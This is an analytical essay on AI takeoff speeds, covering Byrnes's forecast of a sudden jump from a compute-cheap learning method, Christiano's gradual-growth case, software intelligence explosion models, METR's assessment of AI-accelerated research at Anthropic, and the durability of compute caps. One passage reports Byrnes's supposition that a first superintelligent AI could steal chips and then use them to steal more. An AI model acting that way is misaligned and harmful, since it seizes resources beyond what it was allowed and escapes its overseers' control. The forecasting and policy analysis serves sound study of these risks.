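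If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is right, the brain learns from little data without doing an enormous amount of computation, which gives some reason to expect that AI could too. But that estimate is very uncertain, and when Byrnes predicts that training will take little compute, he relies mainly on guesses about the brain's computation, not on its sample efficiency.

A small lab could benefit from a method that used more compute if the data it replaced were expensive enough. Suppose an expert charges $100 to write one good example. At the $3 an hour used earlier for an H100, $100 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, so a method that made the example unnecessary would be worth using if it took less compute than that. Ordinary web text costs almost nothing, so replacing it would not save enough to offset the cost of the chips.

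With ordinary text, a small lab gains from a data-saving method only if it also saves compute. If a method needs a tenth of the tokens but does 100 times as much work on each, training a given model takes ten times the compute. A rich lab that has run out of good text would readily use such a method, but a lab with a tenth of its chips couldn't. If the work per token stays the same, the small lab can train a model that only the rich lab could train before.

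## What each answer implies for the pace of capability growth

If a small team finds a learning method that needs as little compute as the brain's, Byrnes expects a very sudden jump in capability. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models take millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. He expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most.

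He takes the low estimate of zero seriously because he expects a full training run to last only a couple of weeks, so one run could take the method past both points. The resulting system would still have gaps in its knowledge. It might start with no knowledge of cryptocurrency, for example, but surpass any human expert's knowledge after a day of reading and experimenting.

AI that improves AI plays little part in this forecast. Byrnes agrees that such a system would be an excellent AI researcher, but thinks the important jump would already have happened by then. He also doubts that anyone would sell the method before that jump, because a developer with tiny compute bills would have no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. The jump would therefore come with little economic warning.

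### Whether a worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for gradual growth. It argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of superintelligence would transform the world, so economic growth would speed up before superintelligence itself arrived.

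According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The argument works well for language models, because a slightly worse one writes slightly worse code and people still pay for it. It works less well for a method that has to compete with language models. A half-finished brain-like system might do nothing that existing chatbots don't do better, so it would attract little money or attention until it passed them. But strong language models also make the jump at that point smaller, because if they have already transformed the economy by the time the new method works,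 it has less left to change.

### What the rich labs would do with the method

A rich lab would have every reason to adopt such a method at once, because trying it would take very little of its compute. Byrnes expects the method to need a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP if Google's PaLM is the example. A frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 400,000 times as large. Developers who increased their training runs fourfold a year would need more than nine years to scale up that far, but a lab that already had the chips could do it in its next run.

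If the method kept improving with scale, capability would jump twice, first with the small team's discovery and again within months, when a rich lab built a much larger version. The second jump would be more abrupt than anything the small team could manage, because rich labs could use the chips they had bought for language models.

Whether the second jump comes early enough to matter depends on how long the last stretch to superintelligence takes and how much of the work outsiders can see. If it takes two years and the team publishes as it goes, a rich lab that needs three months to copy a method will probably get there first. If the team covers that stretch in a single secret training run, other labs have nothing to copy until the run ends. Small teams therefore have an advantage mainly at the fast end of Byrnes's forecast. He adds that the first superintelligent AI could use its head start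 to steal chips, then use those chips to steal more.

He also expects that once people know how the method works, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. A developer that wanted to proceed slowly would need excellent secrecy and a long lead, and he thinks it could gain months of extra testing at best.

### If progress follows compute

If nobody finds a method like this and most gains come from scale, capabilities can grow only as fast as labs add chips. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

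The leading labs' compute has been growing faster than the total supply, which is possible only if their share increases. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the compute coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the amount these two labs add kept growing fourfold a year while the total added grew 2.5-fold, they would need all the new compute in a little over two years.

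How much a chip slowdown would reduce capability growth depends on why methods improve. Suppose that capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, and that training compute has been growing fourfold a year. The table compares two extremes. In one, methods become three times as efficient each year, whatever happens to compute. In the other, they become more efficient only because training runs get larger.

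| Yearly growth in training compute | Pace of progress if methods improve anyway | Pace if every gain depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5x | 81% | 66% |
| None | 44% | 0% |

A slowdown in compute growth would not help a compute-poor lab catch up. In the middle column, a lab with a tenth of the leader's effective compute trails by 11 months when compute grows fourfold a year, and by 14 months when it grows 2.5-fold. The lag is longer because both labs take more time to cover the same tenfold gap in effective compute.

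### If AI systems do the research

Capabilities could keep accelerating without more chips if AI systems improved their own software. A better model does better research, and more efficient software lets a lab run more copies of it on the same hardware. Those copies improve the software again. Researchers call this feedback loop a *software intelligence explosion*.

Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much each round of research achieves. Let E be all the research effort so far and S the efficiency of the software. Epoch AI defines the returns to research, r, so that doubling E multiplies S by 2^r:

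$$S \propto E^{\,r}$$

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number of copies a lab can run is proportional to S. Each doubling of total research effort requires twice as much work as the previous doubling, but there are 2^r times as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

With r = 2, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and all the doublings after the first would together take another year. With r = 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, so progress continues but slows. At the threshold, r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. No real system could double forever, so a value above 1 means progress accelerates until something else stops it.

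Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many are based on software improving threefold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now thinks tenfold is closer, which would roughly double those estimates, since r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). But some of the gains attributed to research may have come from larger training runs. If a few scale-dependent advances explain most of the past improvement, the true returns to research are lower.

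### Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop it

Forethought draws two opposite conclusions from scale-dependence, one of which is that an AI research team with a fixed supply of chips might make much slower progress than the historical record suggests. It cites the older projection by Gundlach and colleagues, in which software became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute labs were actually using, but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that constant scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

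However, the same finding makes the historical record a worse guide to future progress. If some methods become useful only above a certain amount of compute, researchers who have just reached 10²⁷ FLOP have barely started looking for the methods that work there. AI systems that started with runs of 10³² FLOP might find many more. Forethought compares this with organizing people, where there is probably more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten well.

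Ho describes several ways AI researchers might get around a shortage of training compute. They might find methods that scale unusually well, find many methods that each bring a large gain at any scale, or build better practice environments for reinforcement learning, which would improve the data without a larger training run. Ho suspects that the first two are hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already. Ho estimates about a 15 percent chance that, after AI automates the research, software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in a single year.

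Coordination is a separate limit. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could make slow progress if nobody can divide the work among them and combine the results.

### How AI researchers change the contest

While people do the research, a lab with ten times the compute can run ten times the experiments but doesn't necessarily have ten times the talent. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple model in which

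$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If two labs have equally good human teams, the model implies that the one with ten times the compute progresses about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). This is close to the 2.7x implied by the guess in the reply to Josephson. Once AI systems supply the labor, the richer lab can also run ten times as many AI researchers, and the model implies that it progresses ten times as fast.

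Trammell's objection would reduce this advantage. If ten times as many AI researchers did only about three times as much useful work, the rich lab would progress about five times as fast as the poor one. Either way, the poor lab is worse off than when both labs relied on human researchers.

The exception is a poor lab that already has a large private advance. In the running example, the poor lab has 1 unit of compute and a 30x method, and the rich lab has 10 units. If the method also reduces the compute needed to run models, the poor lab has three times the rich lab's effective compute and can do research three times as fast. Suppose the rich lab's first doubling of research effort would take 12 months, so the poor lab's takes 4. The table shows each lab's effective compute once the rich lab has copied the 30x method, assuming each lab keeps its later improvements secret.

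| Returns to research, r | Time until rich lab copies the 30x method | Poor lab | Rich lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 42 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 52 | 370 |
| 2 | 4 months | 120 | 430 |
| 2 | 7 months | 1,920 | 600 |

With low returns, the rich lab regains the lead as soon as it copies the method. With r = 2, the poor lab gets too far ahead to be caught if copying takes seven months, but not if it takes four. A software intelligence explosion could therefore make a short lead permanent, but only for a lab that was ahead when the loop started, which today would be one of the richest labs.

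### What small teams can get

A small team can rent AI systems that do research instead of building its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are getting better at this work.

A well-funded start-up could afford to use coding agents as heavily as OpenAI's top users do. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that daily spending on coding agents by the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 each at the start of the summer to over $7,000 each by the end of August. At that rate, a team of 50 would spend about $90 million over 250 working days. A university group couldn't pay for a month of this, but Flapping Airplanes could pay for more than a decade with the $1 billion it raised in October, if it bought nothing else and usage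 stopped growing.

Rented researchers would help most with the kind of search Byrnes describes, where ideas are scarce and experiments on toy models cost very little, and least where each idea needs a large test. But rich labs can run the same search with better models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger unreleased models and use them with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do, though that number is only a rough guess. The supply of AI labor is also growing quickly for whoever can afford it. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects growth to slow.

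### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had in the two years to October 2025.

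Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it understands that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

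Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of what METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently believes its rivals would gain from knowing how it works, as one would expect if some of its lead came from methods and not just chips.

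If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Let c be the yearly growth in training compute and s the yearly growth in the efficiency of methods, both measured in logarithms. Overall progress is c + s. To double it without buying chips any faster, methods have to improve at a rate of c + 2s, which is

$$\frac{c+2s}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

times as fast as before. If training compute grows 4x a year and methods improve 10x, that comes to about 2.6.

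*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3. Cotra assumes labor and experiment compute are equally important, so labor alone has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She settles on roughly 10x because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

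Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research compute is a different quantity. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. If labor and research compute grew by the same factor, labor would explain 55 percent of the combined effect, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

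If AI labor caused most of the acceleration, a compute-poor lab could get much of the same benefit by renting models. But if the labor was useful only because Anthropic could also run many more experiments, renting models would help such a lab much less.

### Forecasts that disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel describes revising a forecast within about three months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

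Part of the evidence was Patel's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for tracking how much research AI does.

Patel argues mainly from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without showing much ability to invent new theories. Patel thinks these strengths are worth more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI labs mostly want recipes that work, while mathematicians want theories. According to Patel, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of its ingredients were already known.

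The comparison leaves out the compute needed to check an idea, which is small for a proof but can be large for a training recipe. Patel's forecast could still be right, but the labs with the most compute would benefit first.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years, with roughly fixed compute, at 10 to 20 percent. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an explosion above 50 percent and thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Both accept that faster AI research is possible, but they disagree mainly about whether the feedback continues for many orders of magnitude before it fades.

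Christiano's view has also changed. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. That would leave little time for the four-year doubling of world output that he once predicted would come first. He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A rival that stole a superintelligence would catch up without discovering anything, though it would still need chips to run it.

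### How long a compute cap would hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. It also says that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time.

Suppose a model needs F FLOP with today's methods, and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year. The model fits under the cap after

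$$t = \frac{\ln(F/10^{24})}{\ln k}$$

years. The table gives the result for a model at today's frontier of about 10²⁷ FLOP and for a hypothetical one that would need 100 times as much.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10²⁷ FLOP model fits | Years until a 10²⁹ FLOP model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 3 | 5 |
| 3x (the treaty proposal) | 6 | 10 |
| 1.9x (Forethought's rate at fixed compute) | 11 | 18 |
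| 1.3x (Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms) | 26 | 44 |
| 1.1x (barely falling) | 72 | 121 |

If the compute needed to match today's frontier models falls threefold a year, regulators could keep that capability out of reach only by lowering the cap on training compute just as quickly. After about six years the cap would be 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at full speed can do in 12 days, and no inspector could find every computer capable of that. If the compute needed barely falls without larger training runs, the original cap could last for decades, and regulators would only have to watch clusters of hundreds of chips.

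The lower rates are probably too optimistic for capabilities that already exist, because developers could use models trained before a cap took effect to train smaller ones. This distillation can't go beyond existing models, so a cap should work better against new capabilities than against the spread of old ones.

The treaty proposal would also restrict algorithmic research, a measure it calls controversial and normally a bad idea. Forethought thinks scale-dependence weakens the case for this restriction as long as the cap holds, because fewer methods would become more valuable over time. If training runs keep growing, Forethought expects research restrictions to fail, because bigger runs make good methods easier to notice. That is a problem for *AI 2040*, a plan from Kokotajlo's group to increase training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

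A limit on the size of individual runs would also leave rich labs free to do a huge amount of research. Every discovery in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Colossus 2 could complete about 3,500 runs of that size in three months. Tadepalli therefore favors rules that restrict research compute. Such rules would slow the leaders most and could narrow their advantage over compute-poor labs.

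None of these limits would stop the method Byrnes expects. Its training run would use 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 1/400 of the cap. He thinks knowing where the giant data centers are and what code they run would help governments only slightly. They would have to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and post the results online. Byrnes considers that so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time.
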